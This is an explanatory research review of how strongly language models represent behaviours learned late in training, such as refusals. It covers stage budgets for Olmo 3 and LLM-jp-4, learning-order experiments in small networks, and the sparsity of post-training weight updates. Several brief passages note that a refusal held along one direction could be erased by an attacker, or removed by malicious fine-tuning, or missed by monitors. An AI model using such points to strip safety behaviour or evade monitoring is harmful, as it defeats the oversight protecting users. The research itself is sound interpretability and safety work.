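# How Strongly Language Models Represent Behaviors Learned Late in Training

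## What does it mean for a behavior to be weakly represented?

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, and in doing so it picks up grammar, facts, some programming and much else. The resulting base model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse to help with a crime. Developers add those behaviors in post-training.

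Models therefore learn refusals and manners late, from a small share of the total training, and may represent them more weakly than grammar. If so, a little extra training might remove a safety behavior, and a monitor that reads the model's internal state might miss it. But "weakly represented" can mean several things, and a behavior can be weak in one sense and strong in another.

### How much training each stage gets

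Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the proportions well because its developers published the data and settings for every training stage. The figures below are for the 7-billion-parameter version that writes out its reasoning before it answers (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A token is a word or a piece of one, and the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights.

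| Stage | What the model learns from | Amount | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers and other text | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Midtraining | Selected code, mathematics, questions and instructions | 100 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with short ones | 50 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example replies to imitate | 45.4 billion tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
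| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse replies | 150,000 pairs | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for the model's own replies | About 105,000 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last three rows cover post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example replies. Preference training makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Olmo 3 does this with direct preference optimization (DPO), whose objective also penalizes the model for moving far from where it started. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

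Pretraining thus used about 130 times as many tokens as supervised fine-tuning. The ratio is above 1,000 for LLM-jp-4, a newer Japanese model. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly 12 trillion tokens before post-training, followed by 10.8 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning and a round of DPO, with no reinforcement learning. Only a small share of the fine-tuning data concerns safety. For Olmo 3, it is about 90,000 of 2.27 million examples, or 4%. The LLM-jp-4 team repeated its dedicated safety dataset sixteen times, and it still made up only 0.2% of the fine-tuning tokens.

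The line between early and late is less sharp than it looks in the table. The Olmo team put instructions and written-out reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. Post-training also has early and late parts. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback comes after separate rounds on automatically checkable tasks and on software engineering. The data for a stage also don't always show what the model learned there. When the Olmo team extended reinforcement learning on its 32-billion-parameter model, the model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although the prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat and had no safety category.

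### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Most of the short debate over how deep post-training goes has centered on the superficial alignment hypothesis. In the 2023 paper *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. They proposed that a model gains its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. Other researchers added support by adapting models through changes to under 1% of the parameters, or through a well-designed prompt and no training at all. Critics replied that on many tasks performance keeps improving well past a handful of examples. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) blame the dispute on undefined terms and propose measuring the length of the shortest program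 that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. They found that 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, were enough to bring the pretrained 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where none of the pretrained models they tested scored above 29.6% unaided. Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After post-training, anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference, though part of that drop may be because the post-training mix included training data for the same problems. These results concern how much information it takes to bring a behavior out, but they leave open how the model represents the behavior once it is there, since a very short program could in principle switch on something that is hard to remove.

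### Weights, activations and features

Studying how a model represents a behavior requires looking inside the model. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has 32 layers, which process the text one after another, and each layer produces 4,096 activations for every token. We can treat those 4,096 numbers as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where the point's position depends on the input.

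*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines a feature as a property of the input that matters for the task, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. For refusals, the obvious feature is whether a request is harmful. The paper defines a feature's representation as the part of the activations that one can predict from the feature's value. The model's behavior need not depend on that part, so the definition is easy to apply, but a representation can have no effect on behavior.

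If harmful requests tend to lie on one side of the space and harmless ones on the other, the axis that separates them is a direction. Several directions together span a subspace. Researchers have two standard ways of looking for directions. Principal component analysis, which needs no labels, finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. A linear probe uses labeled examples to learn a weighted sum of the activations that is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones.

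A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it or even that training put it there. In a small network that Lampinen and colleagues studied, a linear readout could recover one simple feature with at least 98% accuracy before the network was trained.

### Five kinds of weakness

With these terms in hand, the claim that a model represents a late-trained behavior weakly can mean any of the following:

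- The behavior's feature explains little variance. Knowing whether a request is harmful then helps very little in predicting the activations, because they vary mostly for other reasons.
- The behavior occupies few dimensions. If a model signals "refuse" along a single direction, someone who erases that direction may erase the refusals with it.
- The behavior depends on few layers, so that most of the network does the same thing as before post-training.
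- The behavior depends on few tokens of the response. Post-training might change the opening words of a reply, where a refusal usually begins, and leave later predictions close to those of the base model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which captures how far two models' probabilities for the next token differ at each position.
- Further training removes the behavior easily. Here the measure is how many examples or training steps it takes before the model stops refusing.

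The literature often treats these as aspects of one property. For instance, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) connects the superficial alignment hypothesis with findings that post-training mostly alters early tokens, and discusses them alongside work on low-dimensional safety directions and malicious fine-tuning attacks. These findings may well share a cause, but that needs to be shown. Variance, dimensions, layers and tokens describe the finished model, whereas ease of removal describes how it changes under further training, which depends on the new data as much as on the model.

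Some of these properties may also not be defects. A behavior represented along a single direction is easy for an attacker to remove, but it is equally easy to monitor.

### Variance explained

Of the five, variance has the most exact definition, and the controlled experiments on learning order rely on it. Write φ(I) for the activations that the model computes for input I, after subtracting their average over all inputs. Write f(I) for the feature's value, say +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. Linear regression finds the list of numbers W that makes W·f(I) the best available guess at the activations:

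W* = the W that minimizes the average of ‖φ(I) − W·f(I)‖²

The variance explained is the share of the total variation that this guess accounts for:

R² = 1 − (average of ‖φ(I) − W*·f(I)‖²) ÷ (average of ‖φ(I)‖²)

Lampinen and colleagues fit W on one set of inputs and compute R² on another, so that overfitting does not inflate it.

The regression predicts the activations from the feature, which is the reverse of using a probe to read the feature from the activations. The two can disagree widely because a probe only has to find some combination of activations that tracks the feature, and it can ignore the rest. In the regression, all the other activity lowers R² by adding to the total variance in the denominator.

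The measure can overstate or understate how strongly a feature is represented. Lampinen and colleagues made the features in their experiments statistically independent, so no two explain the same variance. In real requests, however, harmfulness correlates with topic, tone and vocabulary, so a regression will attribute to harmfulness some variation that belongs to those. The measure can also miss some of the activity a network uses to compute a complicated feature in intermediate steps, because that activity may not correlate with the final yes or no.

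### An example with two features

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Feature A sets the first to +3 or −3, and feature B sets the second to +1 or −1. The features are independent, and each takes its two values equally often.

Every input then gives a point at a squared distance of 3² + 1² = 10 from the center. If we know A, we can predict the first activation exactly, which leaves a squared error of 1² = 1 from the second, so A explains 1 − 1/10, or 90%, of the variance. If we know only B, the squared error is 3² = 9, so B explains 10%. The first principal component is the axis of A, so a plot of that component alone would show two clusters and no sign of B.

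A probe can still recover both features perfectly, since the sign of each activation gives the answer. B is therefore weak when measured by variance, but it is as readable as A and, like A, occupies one dimension. A later layer could also multiply B's activation by three to match the scale of A's.

B is easier to flip than A. Moving the point by 2 flips B, while flipping A takes a move of 6, from +3 to −3. If each activation carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1, a probe that checks the sign misreads A about 0.1% of the time and B about 16% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the probe almost never misreads B. So low variance matters when it is low relative to the disturbances that actually occur in the model, and R² does not measure variance relative to those disturbances.

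The activations also don't determine how easily further training would remove B, or whether B would disappear before A. Suppose one weight of size 3 produces A's activation and one weight of size 1 produces B's. If new training shrinks both weights by the same amount at each step, B disappears in a third of the time A takes. But if the new training shrinks only the first weight, A disappears and B remains, even though A accounted for 90% of the variance.

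A trained network can also compute a feature accurately when that feature explains little of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that Lampinen and colleagues trained to report two features of strings of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input. The hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which can't be predicted from any single input. The network reported both perfectly on new data. In the last layer before the output, where both tasks need the same kind of simple readout, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. The top two principal components separated the inputs by the easy feature alone. Most of the individual units that carried information about the hard feature responded more to the easy one. Ranking features by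 variance would therefore greatly understate how well the network computes the hard feature.

### What else changes when training comes late

Behaviors learned late in training usually differ from early ones in several ways besides timing. So if someone measures a real model and finds that harmfulness explains less variance than some feature from pretraining, timing may not be the reason.

Behaviors learned late in training have less data behind them, as the token counts for Olmo 3 and LLM-jp-4 show. This could be enough to make them weakly represented, because Lampinen and colleagues found that how common a feature is in the training data also affects how strongly a network represents it.

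Later training stages have different objectives from pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns to predict whatever text comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, the LLM-jp-4 team counted errors only on the assistant's reasoning and answer, not on the user's message. DPO is designed to keep the model near its starting point, so a small change after DPO is partly intended.

The learning rate is lower late in training than in pretraining. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the peak rate in supervised fine-tuning is 1/6 of the peak in pretraining. It is 1/300 of the pretraining peak in reinforcement learning and less than 1/3,000 in preference training. Smaller steps tend to change the weights less, whatever the model is learning.

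Sometimes the behavior is also harder to compute. Judging whether a request is harmful, for example, may be more complicated than recognizing that it is in French. The easy and hard features above show how much the strength of a representation can differ with difficulty alone. Difficulty is hard to separate from learning order because networks tend to learn simple features first, even when they see every feature from the start. Lampinen and colleagues had to reverse the order deliberately to separate them, and found that order explains some of the gap in representation strength but not all of it.

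A clean test of whether training a behavior late makes it weak would change only the order of training and hold the data, objective, learning rate and difficulty fixed. This is feasible in a small network. Commercial developers do not train their models with the stages reversed, so measurements on released models can show that a late-trained behavior is weak in some sense, but they cannot on their own show that it is weak because it was trained late.

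## Does learning a feature later make its representation weaker?

In small networks, features learned later usually have weaker representations, but learning order explains only part of the gap between strong and weak features. The best evidence comes from Lampinen and colleagues, who trained the same network on the same features in different orders.

### Reversing the order

The network has four hidden layers and learns the easy and hard features described earlier: the value of one input, and whether the sum of four others is odd. When Lampinen and colleagues trained both together, the network mastered the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later. To separate the effect of this early start from that of simplicity, the researchers compared three schedules:

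- Train both features from the start.
- Train the easy feature until the network has mastered it, then add the hard one.
- Train the hard feature until the network has mastered it, then add the easy one.

Training on the easy feature first changed little, since the network learns it first anyway. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance explained but did not close it. The hard feature led while it was the only one in training, but the easy feature quickly overtook it once training on the easy feature began. So a feature that a network learns second can still end up with the stronger representation if it is simple enough.

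### Counting every pattern of inputs

The regression can miss intermediate steps in computing a hard feature. To tell whether the sum of the four inputs is odd or even, a network would naturally start by adding them up. Suppose one unit's activation equals that sum, which ranges from 0 to 4. Over the 16 possible input patterns, the sum averages exactly 2 whether it is odd or even, so knowing which it is doesn't help predict the unit's activation. The regression therefore attributes none of the unit's variance to the hard feature, even though the network uses the unit to compute that feature.

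Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran a broader regression, which predicts the activations from which of the 16 patterns the input contains. It captures the sum and any other intermediate step, as long as the network doesn't mix in unrelated inputs. The easy feature needs no such correction because its one input has only two values. The results depended on both the schedule and the measure:

| What the regression counts for the hard feature | Both features trained together | Hard feature trained first |
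|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer, odd or even | Easy feature far ahead | Easy feature ahead by less |
| All 16 input patterns | Easy feature still well ahead | No gap, or a slight lead for the hard feature |

On the broader measure, learning order matters a great deal, since reversing it removes the easy feature's whole lead. But this measure also counts information the network may not use. Even in an untrained network, the 16 patterns explained more variance than the easy feature did, because random weights carry the raw inputs forward whether or not the network uses them.

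In their 2025 restatement, Lampinen and colleagues conclude that learning order and the variety of ways to compute a hard feature together explain most of the gap. Their example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. One network can compute it from a unit for "at least one" and a unit for "both", while another can use a unit for "only the first" and a unit for "only the second". Each version discards different information, so no transformation can convert one into the other perfectly. But a linear transformation can convert any natural representation of a linear feature into any other. A hard feature's variance therefore tends to spread over more dimensions, and less of it lines up with the final yes or no.

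Even this experiment does not completely separate the effect of order from the effect of training amount. The feature introduced first gets more training in total, because training on it continues after the second is added. Some of the apparent benefit of coming first may therefore come from the extra training.

### Why the early feature keeps growing

In these networks, the easy feature's representation kept growing long after the network had mastered the feature. The variance it explained rose most noticeably while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

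The training loss is probably part of the reason, because it rewards confidence as well as correctness. A network with perfect accuracy can still lower its loss by pushing the "yes" and "no" activations further apart. But that would produce steady growth, so it doesn't explain why the growth sped up as the network learned something else.

A second possible reason is that the easy and hard features share units. In one run, Lampinen and colleagues tracked all 64 units in the last hidden layer. The units that ended up with the most information about the hard feature had started with the most information about the easy feature, and their easy signal grew as the hard one appeared. If training has to amplify a shared unit to make the hard feature readable, it also amplifies the easy feature. The researchers describe this as a cooperative pressure but do not establish the mechanism.

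The pattern also appeared in networks with four features of mixed difficulty. Adding harder features tended to raise the variance explained by the simpler ones, while adding simple features lowered the variance explained by the complex ones. An early feature can therefore keep gaining explained variance during later training, and the gap between it and a later feature may widen after both are fully learned.

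### What low variance changes

Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network uses the directions their regressions found. For each feature, they subtracted the activations the regression predicts when the feature is absent from those it predicts when the feature is present, then added multiples of this difference to the activations for every test input. Moving the activations along the easy feature's direction flipped all the easy answers without changing the hard ones. Moving them along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard answers and changed easy ones only when the multiple was extremely large.

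Much smaller changes to the activations flipped the hard answers, as happened with feature B in the two-activation example. The test changed only activations, so it doesn't show which feature further training would remove first.

Low variance can also affect what a network learns next. The same researchers trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were poor predictors, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both became better predictors, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. If later training generally favors features that are already prominent, a feature's early advantage could grow.

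At least one weakness of the hard feature seems to come from its difficulty rather than from when the network learned it. The feature's information was concentrated in fewer units even when the network learned it first.

### How frequency affects strength

A feature's frequency in the training data also affects how strongly a network represents it. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features. One of each kind was present in 50% of the examples, and the other in 10%. The networks computed all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance in the networks' representations than common ones of the same difficulty. The researchers attribute this to common features effectively receiving more updates, so the network learns them earlier. If so, frequency affects representation at least partly by changing the order in which features are learned.

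Some of the drop, however, follows from how variance is calculated. If a feature is present in a share p of the examples and shifts the activations by a fixed distance d, it explains p(1 − p)d² of the variance. That is 0.25d² for a feature present in half the examples and 0.09d² for one present in a tenth of them. Since the test data had the same frequencies as the training data, the rare features would have explained only 36% as much variance as the common ones even if they had shifted the activations just as far. Measuring harmfulness on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests avoids this problem.

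Frequency also predicts how language models represent facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they looked for a single linear map that approximates how the model gets from the subject to the answer. They tested the map by using it to edit the subject's activations and checking whether the model changed its answer. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, an ancestor of Olmo 3, the edits worked more than 90% of the time on average for relations whose subjects and answers had appeared together about 1,000 times or more in the pretraining data. The 1-billion-parameter version needed around 4,000.

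These thresholds held at every checkpoint, from 41 billion training tokens to 2 trillion. This suggests that frequency matters and timing does not, at least within pretraining. But Merullo and colleagues only studied the data in its existing order and did not hold a relation back to introduce it late. Whether a linear map works is also a different measure of strength from variance explained.

In a more controlled experiment, *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) pretrained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and inserted invented tasks into the text at chosen rates. In one task, the model had to learn an arbitrary ranking of 100 tokens and identify which of two came first. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the ranking showed up in the activations faster when examples were more frequent. At a fixed frequency, it showed up faster in larger models.

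Their simplified theory suggests why frequency, difficulty and order are so hard to pull apart. In a linear network, each feature has a utility:

utility = (share of examples that come from the task) × (variance in the task's answers that the feature accounts for)

The best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility, and training is expected to add features in roughly descending order of utility. A feature that accounts for 10 units of variance in a task making up 1% of the data has a utility of 0.1 (10 × 0.01), the same as a feature that accounts for 0.2 units in a task making up 50%. A complex task spreads its variance over many features, each of low utility. Rare tasks and complex tasks therefore tend to be learned late, and a network that is too small leaves parts of them out.

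Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same and compared showing one in every batch with more widely spaced schedules, such as 100 in every hundredth batch. The widely spaced schedules led to higher loss on the task. Small models in particular lost much of their gain between sets of examples, because updates from the ordinary text partly undid it.

### Where the pattern breaks

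Lampinen and colleagues found several cases in which the simpler or earlier feature was not represented more strongly. One involves dropout, which switches off random units during training. Without dropout, networks represented the easy feature much more strongly with every optimizer tested. With moderate dropout, networks trained to convergence with Adam, a very common optimizer, represented the hard feature slightly more strongly, while those trained with plain gradient descent still favored the easy one.

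The reversal appeared only at the very end of training. When the networks got 90% to 95% of the hard answers right, the easy feature still dominated under every optimizer. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, also showed a fairly consistent pattern on more complex tasks at every dropout level tested. The reversal may therefore matter little for large models, which developers rarely train to full convergence. Still, the 2025 restatement by Lampinen and colleagues somewhat overstates the persistence of the biases by describing them as generally persisting across optimizers and dropout.

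Image networks are a clearer exception to "earlier is stronger", because learning order alone could not have predicted which features they represented most strongly. Researchers trained several networks to report an object's color, texture and shape, and all of them learned color first and shape last. In ordinary convolutional networks, color also explained the most variance. In residual networks, where shortcuts carry each block's input past the block, color explained the most variance only briefly before shape overtook it. When the researchers added two irrelevant objects to each image and reduced the answers to two options, the residual networks favored color and texture again.

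In an appendix, Lampinen and colleagues report mixed results for transformers trained on one feature at a time. These models have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the answers. In the encoder, the ranking of features by variance hardly changed after training on the first few, perhaps because the early encoding was already good enough for later features. In the decoder, the order of training seemed to have a weaker effect than in the simpler networks. Each new feature interfered with the old ones, which then recovered, and the size of the bias changed as training went on. Some features gained variance before training on them began, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

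### Opposite histories, similar accuracy

The order in which a network learns things can have a lasting effect without making any representation weaker. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image networks that started from identical weights. One network learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same stream of all ten digits.

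Of 20 pairs of networks, 16 reached nearly equal accuracy, defined as both networks scoring 97% or better and at most 0.2 percentage points apart. The activations in these matched pairs still had an average difference score of 0.139, and the two networks classified about 3% of test images differently. The score is one minus a standard similarity measure, averaged over two layers, so identical geometry gives zero. In five pairs that trained for longer, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000, so there was no sign that shared training was erasing the effect of their different histories. The result was similar when the two early stages used the same ten digits at different rotations.

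Mutlu also trained new linear classifiers on each network's activations. With 500 labeled examples per digit, accuracy was almost the same for the two networks, differing by 0.09 percentage points. With 50 examples per digit, the gap was 0.58 points. Both networks therefore held much the same information in different arrangements. The result shows that representations depend on training history, but Mutlu did not measure whether each network represented its later digits more weakly. Mutlu also did not compare networks trained in the same order on differently shuffled data, which would show how much of the 0.139, if any, comes from order.

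### When the most recent training stands out

In one experiment on language models, the material taught last left the most distinct trace. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in six stages. Each stage taught facts about a different group of famous people, using made-up aliases instead of their names so the model could not draw on pretraining. The groups were otherwise alike, and each stage made five passes through its data. Timing therefore varied while difficulty and amount of training stayed nearly constant.

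The researchers then averaged the model's activations for each group. Along a single direction, the six averages lined up in exactly the order of training. A linear probe could tell the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases it had not seen. Retraining on an older group moved its average to the most recent end. Training one group for 15 passes instead of five pushed its average further toward that end, so the position reflects both recency and amount of training.

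Aliases that the model had never seen lay at the opposite end from the most recent group. In the later stages, the oldest group had moved so far toward the unseen aliases that it looked like them along this direction, although another projection still separated the two. This is roughly the reverse of the small-network result. A likely reason is that Lampinen and colleagues kept training their networks on the easy feature throughout, whereas here training on each group stopped when the next began. Learning a feature early may strengthen its representation only if later training keeps using that feature.

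The trace of training order was still detectable after 30 more passes through all the groups mixed together, when the probe separated the first group from the last 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The plane that best fits the six averages captured only 1.13% of the variance in the activations. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result is therefore an example, from a real language model, of information that explains little variance but is easy to read with a probe.

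### From small networks to language models

The experiments on small networks show that the order in which a network learns features can affect how strongly it represents them. They provide much less evidence about how large the effect is in a language model, and there are reasons to expect it to be smaller or larger than in the small networks.

Larger networks may be less affected by learning a feature late. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained image classifiers first on randomly labeled pictures and then mostly on correct labels. Narrow networks were less accurate than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels. The difference nearly vanished in wide networks, apparently because they could use fresh units for the new task. Lampinen and colleagues found that width made little difference to the variance gap and that depth increased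 it. The two results are compatible because Harwani and Zheng measured how well networks learn late material, while Lampinen and colleagues measured how strongly networks represent material they have already mastered.

Harwani and Zheng found that early data hampered later learning in language models of up to 1 billion parameters. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended with a higher loss on English than models trained on English from the start. Mixing in some English early reduced the gap. But the models that started with English saw it in 87.5% of training steps, compared with 37.5% for the others, so the gap could reflect the amount of English as well as the order. The comparison also measures only loss, not how strongly the models represent any feature.

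The small networks also differ from language models in how their features relate to each other. Lampinen and colleagues gave each feature its own inputs, so learning one didn't help the network learn the other. A language model that learns to refuse after pretraining already has representations of crime, weapons and polite English. If it can reuse them, the late behavior could depend on strong early features.

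A feature like harmfulness may also explain little variance simply because it has few possible values, regardless of when the model learned it. In transformers trained on simple English sentences, features with many possible values, such as which noun is the subject, explained more variance near the output than yes-or-no features did. Harmfulness is often treated as a yes-or-no feature, while the next token in a language model's output can be any of tens of thousands.

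These causes are hard to separate by observing ordinary training runs. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) compared the order in which models learned the same examples under two different training mixtures and found a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that how late an example is learned depends largely on the example itself. It is less clear whether the relevant property is difficulty. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, raises the possibility that networks just favor frequent patterns, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent in real data.

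The insertion method of Huang and colleagues would make the clean test described earlier possible for language models. Researchers could introduce the same invented task at different points in pretraining and compare how much variance it explains at the end of pretraining. They would also have to control for recency, because a task that appears early and then stops has more time to fade.

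## How large are the weight changes made by post-training?

Post-training usually changes a model's weights much less than pretraining does. Among its stages, supervised fine-tuning can move the weights more than a hundred times as far as preference training does. When a developer releases the weights from before and after a stage, anyone can measure the change by subtracting one set from the other.

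### Measuring a weight update

A language model keeps most of its weights in matrices, each of which turns a list of input activations into a list of outputs. If W₀ is a matrix before a training stage and W₁ the same matrix after it, the weight update is ΔW = W₁ − W₀. Researchers usually give its size relative to the original weights:

relative norm = ‖ΔW‖ ÷ ‖W₀‖

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A relative norm of 0.01 means the update is 1% as large as the weights it changes.

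Rank counts the independent directions that an update uses. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. The strength of each piece is its singular value, and the rank is the number of singular values above zero. A trace of noise makes nearly all of them nonzero, so researchers often prefer the stable rank, which gives weak directions little weight. With σ₁ as the largest singular value:

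stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) ÷ σ₁²

An update with one singular value of 10 and 100 singular values of 1 has rank 101, but its stable rank is (100 + 100) ÷ 100 = 2.

Sparsity is the share of individual weights that stay the same. A sparse update can have a high rank and a dense one a low rank, as two updates to a 4-by-4 matrix show:

| | Only the four diagonal entries change, each by 1 | All 16 entries change by 1 |
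|---|---|---|
| Norm | 2 | 4 |
| Sparsity | 75% | 0% |
| Rank | 4 | 1 |
| Stable rank | 4 | 1 |

The last measure is the update's overlap with the main directions of the pretrained weights, those where W₀ has its largest singular values. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random update would have about 1.2% of its squared norm in any given 50 directions. A much higher share in the top 50 means that training has built on the main directions, and a lower share means that it has avoided them.

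### How far each stage moves the weights

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured released versions of Olmo 3 and two other open model families, Tülu 3 and Zephyr:

| Stage | Relative norm of the update |
|---|---|
| Long stretches of pretraining, including midtraining | 0.37–0.38 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15–0.16 |
| Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model | 0.0006–0.0015 |
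| DPO | About 0.0001–0.001 |

Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the much lower learning rates in preference training and reinforcement learning explain much of the difference in the size of weight changes between the later stages. The small updates are therefore poor evidence that models learn late behaviors only weakly.

The idea that fine-tuning needs few dimensions is older than these measurements. Around 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues found that fine-tuning could come close to full performance while adjusting a model along only a small number of dimensions, known as the task's intrinsic dimension. Hu and colleagues built on this in 2021 with LoRA, which freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A:

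W₁ = W₀ + (α/r)BA

In LoRA, r is the chosen rank of the weight update and α sets its scale. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, rank-1 LoRA trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA's success shows that a low-rank update is enough for many tasks, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't limit the rank and may produce a quite different update.

### The sparse updates of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning leaves most stored weights exactly as they were. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared public models before and after this stage, counting DPO and similar methods as reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model that went through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning,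 86% were unchanged.

The changed weights seem to be enough to reproduce the effects of training on performance. When the researchers repeated two training runs with all the other weights frozen, the new models performed as well as the originals or better, and over 90% of their weights matched. The updates were spread across nearly all the matrices and their rank was more than 99% of the maximum, so they did not resemble LoRA updates. However, rank includes directions with very small changes, so it doesn't show how many directions mattered.

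Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which misses real changes to very small weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test that scales with the size of the weight. They found lower sparsity on recent models, but still a wide gap between the two kinds of training:

| Model family | Unchanged after supervised fine-tuning | Unchanged after reinforcement learning |
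|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.8% | 36.3–53.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.6% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 18.8% | 68.3% |

Across all the models they tested, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged.

The gap depends heavily on the training data. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses text the model didn't write, while in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own replies. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on data unlike the model's own writing left only about 7% unchanged. The share of weights left unchanged therefore seems to depend more on how close the data are to what the model would already write than on the training method. Removing the KL penalty, which keeps a model near its starting point, made almost no difference, with 68.8% of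 weights unchanged without it and 69.8% with it.

### Does number precision explain the sparsity?

Developers usually run and store models in bfloat16 (bf16), a format that keeps only two to three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) point out in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a weight in this format changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At a typical reinforcement learning rate of 0.000003, a visible change would take around 26 steps in the same direction.

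In experiments on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of their bf16 values stayed the same. Training also kept a more precise 32-bit master copy of the weights, where the small changes could add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in one reinforcement learning run on a 30-billion-parameter model, only 0.54% of the weights in the 32-bit copy stayed the same after an update.

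The most direct evidence comes from Shiromani, who reran the released DPO recipe for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model twice, with 32-bit master weights. After rounding to bf16, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights were identical to their starting values, compared with 47.9% in the released model.

Some training runs keep no master copy, so rounding discards small updates. In Shiromani's tests of this setup, up to 99% of the weights could never change at the lowest learning rate. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), such runs need higher learning rates to compensate. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that plain gradient descent gives much sparser updates than Adam, probably because Adam enlarges updates that would otherwise be lost to rounding.

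Rounding doesn't fully explain the sparsity. Training moves nearly every weight a little, but changes to a small share of them can produce most of the improvement. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026), a follow-up from the group that first reported the sparsity, ranked a 1.7-billion-parameter model's weights before training by how sensitive its output probabilities were to each. Reinforcement learning on only the top 0.1% of weights gave 85% of the improvement from full training on mathematics problems, and the top 5% gave 99%. Random sets of the same size did far worse.

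### Where the updates point

Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning avoids the main directions of the pretrained weights, while supervised fine-tuning targets them. They approximated each weight matrix by its strongest directions and labeled the largest entries of this approximation principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and weights close to zero more often. It also left the main directions and their singular values almost unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning shifted both.

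Some of this pattern would appear even if the explanation from Zhu and colleagues were wrong. Rounding hides changes to large weights more than changes to small ones, and principal weights tend to be large. Updates from supervised fine-tuning are also often far larger, so they would disturb the main directions more even if they pointed at random. To test their explanation, Zhu and colleagues scrambled two layers without changing what the model computed. In those two layers only, the locations of the changes made by training no longer matched those in an ordinary run. The match therefore depends on the pretrained weights, but scrambling also alters which individual weights are large, so the test can't rule out rounding as the cause.

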